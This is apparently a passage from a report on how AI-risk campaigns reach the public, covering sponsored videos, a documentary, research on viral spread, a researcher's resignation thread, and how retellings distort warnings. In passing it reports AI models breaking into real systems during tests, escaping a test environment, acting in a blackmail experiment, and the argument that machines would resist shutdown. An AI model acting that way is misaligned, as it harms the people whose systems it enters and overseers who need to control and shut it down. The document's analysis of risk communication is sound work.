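A campaign can pay someone who already has an audience instead of buying advertisements. ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and 2026, according to a Washington Post report carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). One paid collaboration brought 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow brought 1.8 million.

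The report doesn't give the prices. Spartz's rule of thumb, which he says is very uncertain, is that a sponsor pays $30,000 to $70,000 for a long video with a million views. At that rate, the SciShow episode would have cost between $54,000 and $126,000. That is more expensive per view than the AI 2027 film but much less risky, because SciShow already had an audience. ControlAI got exposure for its money, but Hank Green, the host who did the paid post, said in a statement that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

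FLI has also funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety, and its application form mentions plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley trained about a dozen experienced creators over eight weeks. It required 60 percent of their output in that time to be about AI's impact on society, which included workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The number of projects and the 60 percent rule don't show how many people heard about loss of control.

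Views can also depend on factors unrelated to budget, such as a video's title. Spartz told an audience at the fellowship that his video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a word based on a detail in the research paper. It then got 10 million views.

In July 2026 nearly 60 creators attended a looser programme in Berkeley called Plz Don't Kill Us, partly funded by MIRI. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that they lived there free for a month and had to post a short video every day, on any subject. One of the organisers, keltan, hoped the programme would get more views per dollar than advertising.

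One of the mentors called the programme a "multi-million-dollar thing". If it cost $2 million, say, it would need about 67 million views to match YouTube advertising at 3 cents per view. With 60 people posting every day for a month, each video would have to average about 36,000 views, but most of the fellows never went viral.

View counts are a poor measure of success. The most-watched video was a joke about a woman who texts her ex-boyfriend. Another, with over 6 million views, debunked false claims about how much water data centres use, which if anything made AI look less harmful. Avalon Warren, a fashion and beauty creator with over 1.3 million followers, came closest to what the organisers wanted with a post about the Hugging Face hacks, because her followers might never search for a video about AI risk. Still, Transformer reports no data on what viewers learned, and the organisers had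 not yet run a full review.

### The audience for The AI Doc

Feature films hold people's attention the longest. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, in which the director Daniel Roher questions AI experts as he prepares to become a father, opened in 786 American cinemas in March 2026. Its ticket sales were $646,020 in the first weekend and about $1.27 million in total, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc*. If the average ticket cost $12, about 106,000 people saw it in a cinema, and each cinema sold about 68 tickets on average over the opening weekend.

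Many more people saw the trailer, which had 5.8 million YouTube views by April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Although the film runs 104 minutes, its cinema audience watched only about 184,000 hours in total, roughly an eighth of the figure for the AI 2027 film. But cinemagoers probably sat through the whole argument, including the experts who disagree, while the average viewer of the AI 2027 film on YouTube left after nine minutes. If understanding the argument takes an hour of explanation, the smaller cinema audience might include more people who understood it.

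The film has since reached Netflix and other streaming services. The Center for Humane Technology says in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that "hundreds of millions of people can now see" it, but this is the number of people with access, not the number who have watched it.

The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit whose founders appear in *The AI Doc*, offers the film's viewers a discussion guide, a report on what laws and product standards should change, and an invitation to join a campaign called the Human Movement. The organisation could count downloads and sign-ups to see how many viewers wanted to do more. Those counts wouldn't show whether the film had changed their minds, because people who choose a documentary about the dangers of AI may well have been worried already.

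## How short messages and viral posts spread

Campaigns pay for most of the attention they get, but occasionally a message reaches millions because people share it. The biggest example in AI safety so far is Jacob Coxon's resignation thread. Research on sharing offers campaigners little guidance on how to produce another.

### Broadcast and person-to-person sharing

A post can reach a million people in two ways. An account with a million followers can show it to all of them at once, which researchers call broadcast. Or one person can share it with a few friends, who share it with a few of theirs, and so on for many rounds. People say a post "went viral" in both cases.

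How far a post spreads from person to person depends on its sharing rate, *r*, the average number of further people who share it because one person did. Suppose 1,000 people share a campaign's post on the first day. If *r* is 0.9, they lead 900 more people to share it, who lead 810 more, and sharing gradually stops. If *r* is 1.1, each round is bigger than the one before until there are too few new people left to reach. The table shows how many people have shared the post in total.

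| Rounds of sharing | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 6,900 | 18,500 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 8,900 | 64,000 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 1,280,000 |

When *r* is below one, the final total is the starting number divided by (1 − *r*). Sharing therefore doubles the campaign's starting audience if *r* is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten if *r* is 0.9. Such a campaign can reach a million people only by starting with a lot of sharers or by getting the post to somebody with a large following.

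Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, looked at which kind of spread produces hits. They traced about a billion cases of someone introducing a video, picture, news story or petition to Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. For each case they worked out who had probably picked it up from whom, and then calculated its structural virality, the average number of steps between any two people who posted it:

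structural virality = (sum of *d*ᵢⱼ over all ordered pairs) ÷ *n*(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of people who posted the item and *d*ᵢⱼ is the number of steps between persons *i* and *j*. If six people share a post directly from a seventh, the average distance between pairs is 1.7. If the first person passes it to two people who each pass it to two more, the average is 2.3, and if the post goes down a single line of seven people, the average is 2.7. A large broadcast has an average of about 2 however many people it reaches, while a long branching chain can have a far higher one.

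Almost nothing that Goel and colleagues traced spread far. On average, ten introductions led to only three further posts, and about one item in 4,000 reached a total of 100 posts. Popular items spread in every pattern from pure broadcast to long chains, but broadcasts mattered most. Even among pictures and videos with more than 10,000 reposts, the median score was below 3. Petitions spread more from person to person, with medians between 7 and 8, perhaps because few celebrities promote them. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) similarly attributes the very largest cascades on the Chinese platform Weibo mainly to broadcast.

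In the simulation that best matched the Twitter data, *r* was only about 0.5. Most simulated posts died out quickly, but a few happened to reach someone with an enormous following. ControlAI's decision to sponsor established YouTube creators therefore looks sensible, because it paid to reach their existing audiences directly instead of relying on people to share the message.

Twitter, now X, has changed a lot since 2012. In *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) note that half of what people see in X's "For you" feed comes from accounts they don't follow. The platform's software can therefore show a post to a large audience even if nobody famous shares it.

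DeVerna and colleagues also warn that platforms usually credit every repost to the original poster, so outsiders have to guess where each person saw it. When they reconstructed the repost chains on Twitter under plausible assumptions, their list of the most influential accounts overlapped with the list from the platform's own data by as little as 10 percent. Accounts that mainly repost other people's material ranked as more influential in the reconstruction. A campaign that picks its allies by counting reposts of their own posts may overlook some of the people who would help it most.

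### Whether emotional or false messages travel further

In *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), Berger and Milkman studied nearly 7,000 New York Times articles to see which ones made the paper's most-emailed list. Articles that stirred readers up with awe, anger or anxiety were more likely to make the list, and sad articles were less likely to. A warning about extinction could spread well or poorly, since some readers will find it alarming and others depressing.

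Brady and colleagues (2017) analysed more than 560,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They found that each extra word that was both moral and emotional, such as "hate", was associated with about 20 percent more retweets. If adding such a word caused the increase, it would raise an *r* of 0.5 to 0.6, and the 1,000 people in the example would grow to 2,500 sharers instead of 2,000. That would be useful, but a single popular account could easily add more sharers.

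The finding may not hold up. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) found that, outside the data used to fit the model, such words predicted the spread of tweets no better than a deliberately absurd measure, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in the tweet. With hundreds of thousands of tweets, meaningless features can look important. The original finding is therefore a weak reason for campaigners to fill their posts with outrage, especially when the outrage might put off half the electorate.

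Vosoughi and colleagues (2018) found in *The spread of true and false news online* that false stories spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly on Twitter than true ones. They followed about 126,000 stories tweeted by some 3 million people, and relied on six fact-checking organisations to tell true from false. They suggested that novelty and emotional reactions might explain the difference. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) reports that false news on Weibo also passed through longer chains of reposts.

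In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) used the same Twitter data to compare true and false stories that had reached the same number of people. The differences in depth and breadth disappeared. Ugander explains in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news* that a story has to spread broadly, deeply or both to reach many people, so false stories had looked deeper and broader only because more of them were big. Juul and Ugander conclude that false news differs from true news mainly in how infectious it is.

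That is still bad for anyone trying to spread an accurate argument. If the careful version of a warning has an *r* of 0.8 and a garbled version has 0.9, the garbled one will end up with twice as many sharers if both start with the same number. The comparison with AI is loose, though, because a fact-checker can't rate a forecast of extinction true or false.

### How Coxon's thread reached 169 million views

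Coxon was a 27-year-old British researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He specialised in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when engineers feed it enormous amounts of text. He had almost no following online when he posted seven messages on X on the evening of 8 September. In the first, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives".

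The post had 86 million views by the next morning, according to Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reported 100 million later that day, and Forlini (2026) reported over 150 million on the afternoon of 10 September. Other reports from around the same time gave lower figures, probably because the count was changing by the hour. The latest count, from the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), was 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts on the morning of 13 September. About half of those views had come by the first morning and nearly nine-tenths within two days.

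Goel and colleagues found that broadcasts and long chains can grow at the same speed, so the thread's rapid growth does not show whether it spread from friend to friend. There were certainly some broadcasts. paddo reports that the Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread went up, and that three AI policy accounts reposted the thread with comments within 15 minutes.

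Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Coxon decided on his own to leave, then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. They quickly helped spread his posts, as did researchers at nonprofits that had been warning of catastrophe for years. Well-known people, including the billionaire investor Bill Ackman, quoted the thread, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı*. By Wednesday night Coxon was explaining himself on CNN, to viewers who may never have used X.

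People still at the companies backed him almost at once. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, replied that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Stanciuc (2026) had reported the reply in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* by 12:30 a.m. San Francisco time. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 percent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

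Some accounts slightly overstate this support. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts Samuel Marks and Joe Benton as two more Anthropic researchers who agreed, but Hindustan Times reports that Benton had left for the research group METR in late August.

Earlier warnings from insiders got far fewer views. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products", and his post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril, and his post got about a million views and 5,000 reposts in two days. On these figures, Coxon's post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's.

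### Why this warning and not the earlier ones

Coxon's position in the industry can't explain much of the gap. Geoffrey Hinton was already one of the most famous people in AI when he left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 amid disputes over safety, had co-founded the company. Coxon's unvested shares probably didn't start the post's spread either, because the post already had tens of millions of views when he discussed them with Axios on the Wednesday.

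paddo thinks the agreement of colleagues made the difference, because companies had met earlier resignations with silence. He borrows Zvi's term "preference cascade", meaning that people who have kept an opinion to themselves start to voice it once they see others doing so. Hubinger certainly replied early enough to help. But researchers also had more reason to comment on a post that everyone was reading, so the attention may have caused some of the agreement. An hourly record of views would help to settle this, because it would show whether they jumped after Hubinger's reply or had already taken off.

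The public was also more worried about AI than it had been in 2024. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks the Hugging Face hacks and OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids move, had made warnings more likely to spread than before. In the week Coxon resigned, Anthropic also disclosed a fourth case of its models breaking into real systems during tests. Lichtenberg also points to the backlash against data centres. By September, more than 70 percent of Americans opposed having one nearby.

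This explains why a warning might do better in 2026 than in 2023, but not why Coxon's did so much better than others that year. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of slowing AI development. The letter came just after reports that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment. The signatories had more standing than Coxon and a more recent incident to point to, yet Lichtenberg notes that politicians responded much less. People may find one young man quitting his job more interesting than a letter with a thousand signatures.

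An essay by Matt Shumer is even harder to explain. In February 2026 Shumer, who runs a small AI company and held no position at a leading lab, posted 5,000 words on how AI would upend office jobs. Kahn (2026) reports in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers* that the essay got 55 million views in 24 hours. Sharma's resignation the same month got about a million in 48 hours. Shumer's essay came out months before the hacks, and its length would normally put people off. The subject may have helped, since jobs also did best in the Seismic message test, but one essay isn't enough to show that.

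Some of Coxon's critics see his resignation as part of a coordinated plot to bring in global regulation that would suit the biggest companies. Lambert calls it "opportunistic media coordination". He suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups beforehand, and points out that Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. An advance interview and a few friends ready to repost are normal for any announcement, and they don't show that the views were fake or that Coxon was insincere.

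They probably made the post more popular, because when *r* is below one, doubling the number of early sharers doubles the final number. This is also the explanation campaigners can do most about, since they can prepare allies and journalists but can't arrange a hack. However, having a network ready wasn't enough when Leike and Sharma resigned, even though many of the same groups were around then and would have been glad to see those posts spread.

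Luck may account for much of the rest. In the simulation by Goel and colleagues, every item was equally infectious, yet only about one in a thousand reached 100 people. The others failed because nobody with a large following happened to pick them up. Lichtenberg also describes what economists call an information cascade, in which people copy those who have already endorsed something instead of relying on their own judgment. A small early advantage can then grow very large. This can happen whether the claim is true or false, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he is right about extinction.

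The most plausible explanation is that public worry and prepared allies made it likely that some warning would spread widely in the autumn of 2026, and that chance had a lot to do with it being Coxon's. The economics blogger Noah Smith, on Noahpinion, lists many of the same possible causes and says he isn't sure why it spread. Coxon was surprised that it did. Lambert thinks nobody involved knew how far it would go, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who now claims to know how to repeat it.

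### Why one success is a poor guide

The Coxon thread alone is a poor guide to what makes a warning spread, because most of its features (an insider, a personal sacrifice, plain language and a frightening deadline) also appear in warnings that hardly anyone remembers. Lichtenberg and Smith between them name seven people who left AI companies over safety before Coxon did (Hinton, Kokotajlo, Sutskever, Leike, William Saunders, Steve Adler and Sharma). That makes one enormous hit in eight, which overstates the success rate because both writers could list only departures that had attracted some notice. A researcher who quit with an equally good thread and got 900 views would be missing from the count.

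Ordinary posts are much less likely to spread widely. If a campaign published one item a day and did as well as the average item in Goel and colleagues' data, it would wait about 11 years for one to be posted 100 times. A group with a large following would do better, but campaigners who think they have two years can't count on one of their posts going viral. They can keep a press contact and a clear explanation ready in case somebody else's does.

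Campaigners could learn more by recording everything they publish, including the failures. Plz Don't Kill Us, for example, has probably produced well over a thousand videos. If the organisers recorded the subject, format, starting audience and views of each one, they could see whether any kind of video did reliably better. They could also assign subjects to creators at random to rule out differences between creators.

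They would still need to measure something besides views. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several. Lichtenberg mistakenly treats 100 million views as 100 million accounts. If each person who saw Coxon's post saw it four times, its 169 million views would have come from about 42 million people. Fewer than one view in 200 led to a like, and about one in 1,000 led to a repost.

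Nor did the post hold people's attention for long. Coxon's first message takes about ten seconds to read. Even if someone had read it in full at every view, that would come to 28 million minutes, a third of what viewers spent on the AI 2027 film. (This leaves out the rest of the thread and all the interviews, which could easily have taken up more time than the first post.)

The 169 million figure is also for the first post alone. In it, Coxon mentioned "self-improving superintelligence" but didn't say what that was or how it could hurt anybody. His line about AI killing everyone came in the third post. Someone who read only the first would have learned that a researcher had quit because he thought two AI companies were reckless, and could reasonably have assumed he was worried about chatbots.

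## How simple messages change the ideas they carry

Jacob Coxon's resignation message kept its exact wording when people reposted it, but those who described it to a friend or wrote a headline about it passed on their own version. Experiments suggest that as people retell a warning, they lose most of the facts but preserve more of the worry.

### What a chain of retellings does to a warning

Psychologists study retelling with transmission chains, in which each person passes a message to the next, as in the children's game of telephone. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) reports on 15 chains of about ten people each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical that may or may not be harmful. They then discussed triclosan with the second person for as long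 as the pair liked, the second talked to the third, and so on.

In the chain of conversations that Moussaïd and colleagues describe in detail, the first participant mentioned 30 pieces of information and the second passed on 13. By the end only three remained, all distorted, along with two that later participants had added. The chains also diverged, with one coming to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding. On average, 53 percent of what came up in one chain's first conversation was missing from another's, and by the tenth conversation 87 percent was.

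Moussaïd and colleagues found that worrying statements about triclosan lasted longer than reassuring ones as people passed information along a chain. They counted the sentences that made triclosan sound dangerous or safe and fitted a curve to each group. On the fitted curves, 24 percent of the worrying statements and 11 percent of the reassuring ones remained at the tenth position.

Their explanation is a loop with two steps. People move towards the tone of what they hear, and then adjust the message to suit their own view before passing it on. They model the first step like this, with worry on a scale from 0 to 1:

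new worry = old worry + 0.45 × (negative share of the message − old worry)

Someone who starts at 0.5 and hears a message that is 80 percent negative ends up at about 0.64. She then leaves out some of the reassuring parts, so the next person hears something more alarming than she did. (The formula is tidier than the data. The line that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted also includes a constant drop of 0.14, perhaps because they asked about chemicals in general beforehand and about triclosan afterwards.)

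In the simulations, the loop also ran in reverse when people were relaxed, gradually turning even an alarming message into a reassuring one. The real participants started out fairly worried about chemicals, with an average of 0.65, which may be why triclosan came to sound worse. If the same thing happens with AI, a warning will become more alarming in a worried town and less alarming in an office full of enthusiasts, and the original argument will have little effect on either result.

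Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, repeated the exercise in writing and tested whether showing people the original information would correct the message. They recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, for 14 chains with eight positions each. Half the chains dealt with nuclear energy, which people tend to dread, and half with food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. At the sixth position each chain split into two branches: in one, the sixth person read only the previous message, and in the other, they also read the original articles.

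Rereading the articles cut the share of distorted statements from 61 to 20 percent. But it didn't restore the original tone of the nuclear messages, and tone didn't clearly differ between the two branches. This comparison involved only seven chains, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

The University of Warwick's press release about the study left out the distinction between facts and tone. It quotes Hills as saying that the more people share information, "the more resilient it becomes to correction". That is a fair description of the tone, but the original articles corrected most of the factual errors.

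Jagiello and Hills also report that messages become more negative faster when their subject is dreaded. Messages about nuclear energy were more negative overall than those about food additives (74 percent of statements against 65 percent) and became more so along the chain, while the trend for food additives wasn't statistically significant. However, the difference between the two trends wasn't significant either, so the evidence that dread speeds up the change is weaker than the paper suggests. It doesn't justify assuming that warnings about human extinction will become more negative especially fast, even though the subject is extremely dreadful.

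Bad news doesn't always spread faster than good news. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, participants could send their neighbours "safe" or "danger" signals before a possible disaster, and false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* found that this depended on experience, since warnings travelled further than false reassurances after the first round. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* found that stress made people exaggerate a danger less, although one might have expected the opposite.

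None of these experiments used a warning about AI. The closest is *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation*, which reports that coverage stressing the risks of generative AI made people see more risk in using it for health advice, whatever else they were told. The chain experiments also began with balanced articles, whereas a campaign's message is alarming from the start. Because it contains less reassurance to lose, people passing it on are more likely to drop or distort its reasons and conditions.

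### The fidelity model and "five words"

Effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety, developed its own account of the problem after some bad experiences with the press. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, written for the Centre for Effective Altruism, Vaughan (2017) argues that the movement should prefer high-fidelity channels, which preserve most of an idea's original meaning. Vaughan judges a channel by how many ideas it has room for, how much detail it allows, whether people there are willing to change their minds, and whether the speaker can adjust the message after seeing how people take it. A long conversation does well on all four criteria, unlike a heated political argument on Twitter, which fails every one.

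Vaughan's main example is "earning to give", the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their salary. Its supporters set out the conditions in a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page thesis, but newspapers ran headlines like "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The Centre then shifted its effort from the mass media to books, podcasts and in-person meetings.

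Vaughan's argument is plausible, but it rests on one bad experience, without measurements. Vaughan worries most that people who first meet a crude version of an idea may never join the movement, which would limit its eventual size. Eventual size matters less to a campaign for a law in the next two years, but it matters a great deal whether supporters are asking for the right law.

Raymond Arnold's *You Get About Five Words* (2019) estimates how much detail people can share as their number grows. If you talk to a colleague for three hours every working day, you can exchange about 4.3 million words in a year. Ten people might all read the same few books. A hundred will realistically have read the same several blog posts, and a thousand will have read the same one. A message meant to coordinate thousands of people can be only about five words long.

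Arnold warns at the top of the post that all the numbers are made up or poorly sourced, but the title doesn't include that warning. *You get about how many words exactly*, a 2026 critique, questions whether "about" allows for being wrong by a factor of 2, 10 or 100, and why the limit should begin at thousands of people rather than millions. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version, *You have about Five Words*, thought that at least a thousand effective altruists had read a book's worth of the same material, which would be a large exception to the limit.

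Arnold's point about five words concerns what a crowd can hold in common and act on together, and the experience of earning to give fits it quite well. Individuals can understand more than that. Nearly everyone whom Hou and colleagues gave a long packet of AI warnings passed a quiz on it. The practical lesson is to decide in advance which five words should be left. One reader of Arnold's essay does this routinely, and reduced his advice on Covid to "Outside, social distance, wear mask."

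The six-word book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* conveys its idea more faithfully than most slogans about AI. It includes the condition for the danger, which directly implies what to do about it. It also accurately reflects the views of MIRI's leaders. But someone who knows only the title couldn't say what "it" is.

### Six ways a warning about AI changes

The press coverage of Coxon's resignation shows most of what can go wrong when people repeat a warning about AI.

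- *A condition drops out.* Coxon said in an interview that there could be a catastrophe in the next few years if alignment fails, meaning if researchers don't manage to make AI pursue the goals people intend. The best-known sentence in his thread has no "if", so here it was the speaker who lost the condition.
- *A possibility becomes a forecast.* Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes a probability to a man who hadn't given one. The number came from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who was talking about a different period.
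- *A date hardens.* The Daily Beast's *AI Insiders Issue Terrifying Warning to All Humanity* reported that three researchers had warned of extinction by 2030. Coxon had spoken of the end of the decade, Hubinger of the next ten years, and Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, of a fear among some developers that it could happen within "the next few years".
- *Future AI gets mixed up with present AI.* Welch (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, summarises the warning as one about the dangers of Anthropic's "rapidly evolving AI models". Coxon's fear was of systems that don't exist yet.
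- *People read human motives into machines.* Coxon said that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems "entirely of their own accord". Nobody had told them to, so the phrase is fair, but a listener could easily hear rebellion or malice in it. The argument that a machine would resist being switched off needs neither.
- *A term stretches.* LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) explained "self-improving superintelligence" as an AI agent's ability to find problems in its own code and fix them without human help. That describes self-improvement but leaves out the superintelligence.

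The seemingly small slip in Chen's headline changes the forecast a lot. Spreading the low end of Hubinger's estimate, 10 percent, evenly over his ten years gives 3 or 4 percent by 2030, depending on whether that means the start or end of the year. The headline more than doubled that figure. (Hubinger may well think the risk is concentrated in the early years, but he didn't say so.) Chen's summary just below the headline gives both men's statements correctly, so anyone who read two more sentences could have spotted the mistake.

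### Coxon's sentence and the headlines about it

Coxon wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He qualified the claim in three ways, by attributing the belief to the builders, writing "could" and giving a time frame. The following evening, according to IBTimes, he added a fourth qualification on CNN: "Right now there's no risk of extinction". He explained that current models could hack things and damage infrastructure but aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale.

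The headlines that repeated the claim differed in how much of it they kept. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* gave the date in nearly his own words, and RadarOnline's *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns* (2026) turned it into a year. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), NDTV's *Jacob's Right* (2026) and Forlini's headline in Fortune had no date. The table compares these with the others.

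| Headline | Says the builders believe it | Keeps "could" | Gives a date | Says current AI isn't the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBTimes | Yes | Yes | "by 2030" | No |
| Welch | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| LBC | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hindustan Times | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| RadarOnline | No | Yes | "by 2030" | No |
| Forlini | No | Yes | No | No |
| TechSpot | No | Yes | No | No |
| NDTV | No | Yes | No | No |
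| Chen | No | "10% chance" | "by 2030" | No |

Nine headlines aren't a representative sample, but surprisingly, eight of them kept "could", the word that seems easiest to drop. Only one kept the point that the people building AI hold this belief. None mentioned that current models are not the danger, but several of the stories appeared before Coxon had said so on television, and a clarification that comes a day late misses most of the coverage.

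If the people who make AI believe it could kill everyone, that is an admission against their own interests. A retelling that leaves them out makes the claim look like the opinion of one 27-year-old, Coxon. But his original sentence was too sweeping, so even a faithful retelling would have overstated the case. In the same thread he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, which is hard to reconcile with AI's builders in general fearing extinction. Alex Turner, who used to work at Google DeepMind, supported him but worded the claim more carefully, writing that "many researchers" believe it.

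The articles varied more than the headlines. Hindustan Times said that Anthropic wants to be the first to build an uncontrollable, self-improving AI. Coxon had written that Anthropic feels it must get there first because it trusts nobody else to act responsibly. That criticizes Anthropic's judgment but doesn't accuse it of wanting to lose control.

EURweb, which covers Black entertainment and culture, was the most careful of the outlets here. *AI Researcher Quits Anthropic with Chilling Warning* explained in only a few sentences that Coxon was predicting what future systems might do, not describing today's, that experts disagree sharply, and that the 10 percent was Hubinger's personal estimate, not Anthropic's. Any outlet, whatever its prestige, can fit these explanations in an article, though not in a headline.

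Even an accurate headline would have left out the argument. RadarOnline quotes an X user who asked how AI could "kill us all" without a nuclear or biological weapon, and complained that nobody could be specific. Another asked whether AI would "magically become a physical entity". Both seem to have received Coxon's claim more or less intact, but without the reasons for it. Using "could" more carefully would not have supplied those reasons.

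### *AI 2027* and "superintelligence"

A title can mislead even when people quote it accurately. The title of *AI 2027*, a scenario AI Futures Project published in 2025, gives a year without indicating what happens then, which helps explain why many news outlets treated an illustration as a forecast.

At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, forecast that even an automated coder would not arrive until late 2029, so anyone who took the forecast from the title would have been about two years too early. By November, the project's forecasts had moved earlier, and 2027 roughly matched its forecast for at least one milestone.

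The title *AI 2027* gives a single year. "Probably around the end of the decade" would have been more accurate, but it would likely have attracted far fewer readers, so the choice is understandable.

"Superintelligence" has a different problem in that its meaning depends on the speaker. Campaigners use it only for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability. The Trump administration has applied "Super Intelligence" to AI in general, which would include a chatbot on somebody's phone. LBC's explanation falls between the two, since a programmer might think it describes tools that already exist.

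A voter who has picked up the broad meaning of "superintelligence" may oppose ControlAI's proposed ban because she thinks it would take away her chatbot. Or she may support the ban, hear that the government has brought in rules on "Super Intelligence", and conclude that the ban is no longer needed, even if the rules cover only products already on sale. Campaigners can't control how a president uses the word, but they can define it every time they use it themselves. However, the definition takes about a dozen words, which is too long for a slogan.

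### In defence of simple messages

Experts often use shorthand. Coxon told WIRED that he had heard "endgame" and "crunch time" inside Anthropic, and people there presumably understood the phrases. Shorthand works among colleagues because they already know the long version. Outsiders lack that knowledge, so the example doesn't show that a slogan will teach them anything.

A better defence is that a crude message can lead people to a more precise one by creating demand for it. If Coxon's thread had been a careful essay with 900 readers, nobody would have invited him onto CNN to explain the difference between current and future AI, and EURweb would have had no reason to tell its audience about self-improving systems or what a personal risk estimate means. It is therefore a mistake to judge a slogan only by its content and ignore what people read next.

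A message also has to be repeated to teach many people. Suppose 10,000 people read a careful explanation and 60 percent of them, or 6,000, understand it. A slogan seen by a million people does equally well if one in a hundred goes on to read the same explanation, and better if the rate is higher. One in a hundred may be optimistic for a social media post. Coxon's first message received less than one like per hundred views, though likes are only a rough guide to how many people looked for more.

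The difficulty is with the other 990,000 people, who have only the slogan. If it leaves them vaguely uneasy about AI, the campaign has probably lost little and may have made them more receptive next time. If it leaves them believing that scientists have predicted the end of the world for 2030, the campaign has made it harder for anyone to get their attention in 2031. A blanket rule for or against simplification doesn't account for this difference between harmless and harmful misunderstandings.

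### Distortions that change what people would vote for

Nobody has tested which of these distortions changes the policies people support. Some of them plainly should, because they alter what the problem is.

Losing the condition may be the worst of these changes, since the condition is usually the part that a law can act on. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" implies that nobody should build it, while "AI will kill us all" doesn't imply any particular action and might lead people to just enjoy the time they have left. Coxon's thread did say that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, but he mentioned this cautiously, near the end, and it was much less quotable than the line about killing everyone. Forlini's headline still complained that he had failed to say what anyone should do.

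Confusing future AI with present AI leads people to support the wrong law. Someone who thinks today's chatbots could cause extinction may be satisfied with strict rules for chatbots. They may also use a chatbot for a month, find it helpful but not very capable, and dismiss the whole warning. Defining superintelligence too broadly causes the same problems.

Changes to the date and the probability mostly affect urgency. A person who believes the chance of extinction is 10 percent by 2030 should favour faster and more expensive measures than one who believes it is 4 percent, but both have good reason to want action.

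Reading human motives into AI probably matters least. Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording made almost no difference to readers' views, and a government would want to be able to shut down a dangerous system whether or not the system meant harm. The habit could still mislead people about the remedy by suggesting that a polite, friendly AI must be safe.

### What keeps a message intact

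Giving people the original text again is the only remedy that either of the chain experiments tested. It removed two-thirds of the distortion but left the tone unchanged. A campaigner who wants the public to get the facts right, and doesn't mind if they stay worried, would be fairly happy with that result. It was less welcome to Jagiello and Hills, who were looking for ways to calm people down. But they gave the articles to people who had agreed to read them, whereas a link at the bottom of a post only helps if people click it.

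Knowing about the subject beforehand may also help. Jagiello and Hills found that people who said they knew more about nuclear energy or food additives changed their opinions less after reading a negative message. Overall, they also passed on a smaller share of negative statements, though for nuclear energy alone only the effect on opinions was clear. This doesn't show that teaching people would have the same effect, because people rated their own knowledge and those who had chosen to learn about a subject may differ from others in many ways. If teaching did have that effect, a public that already understood the argument about AI would be harder to panic after an incident, but also harder to alarm.

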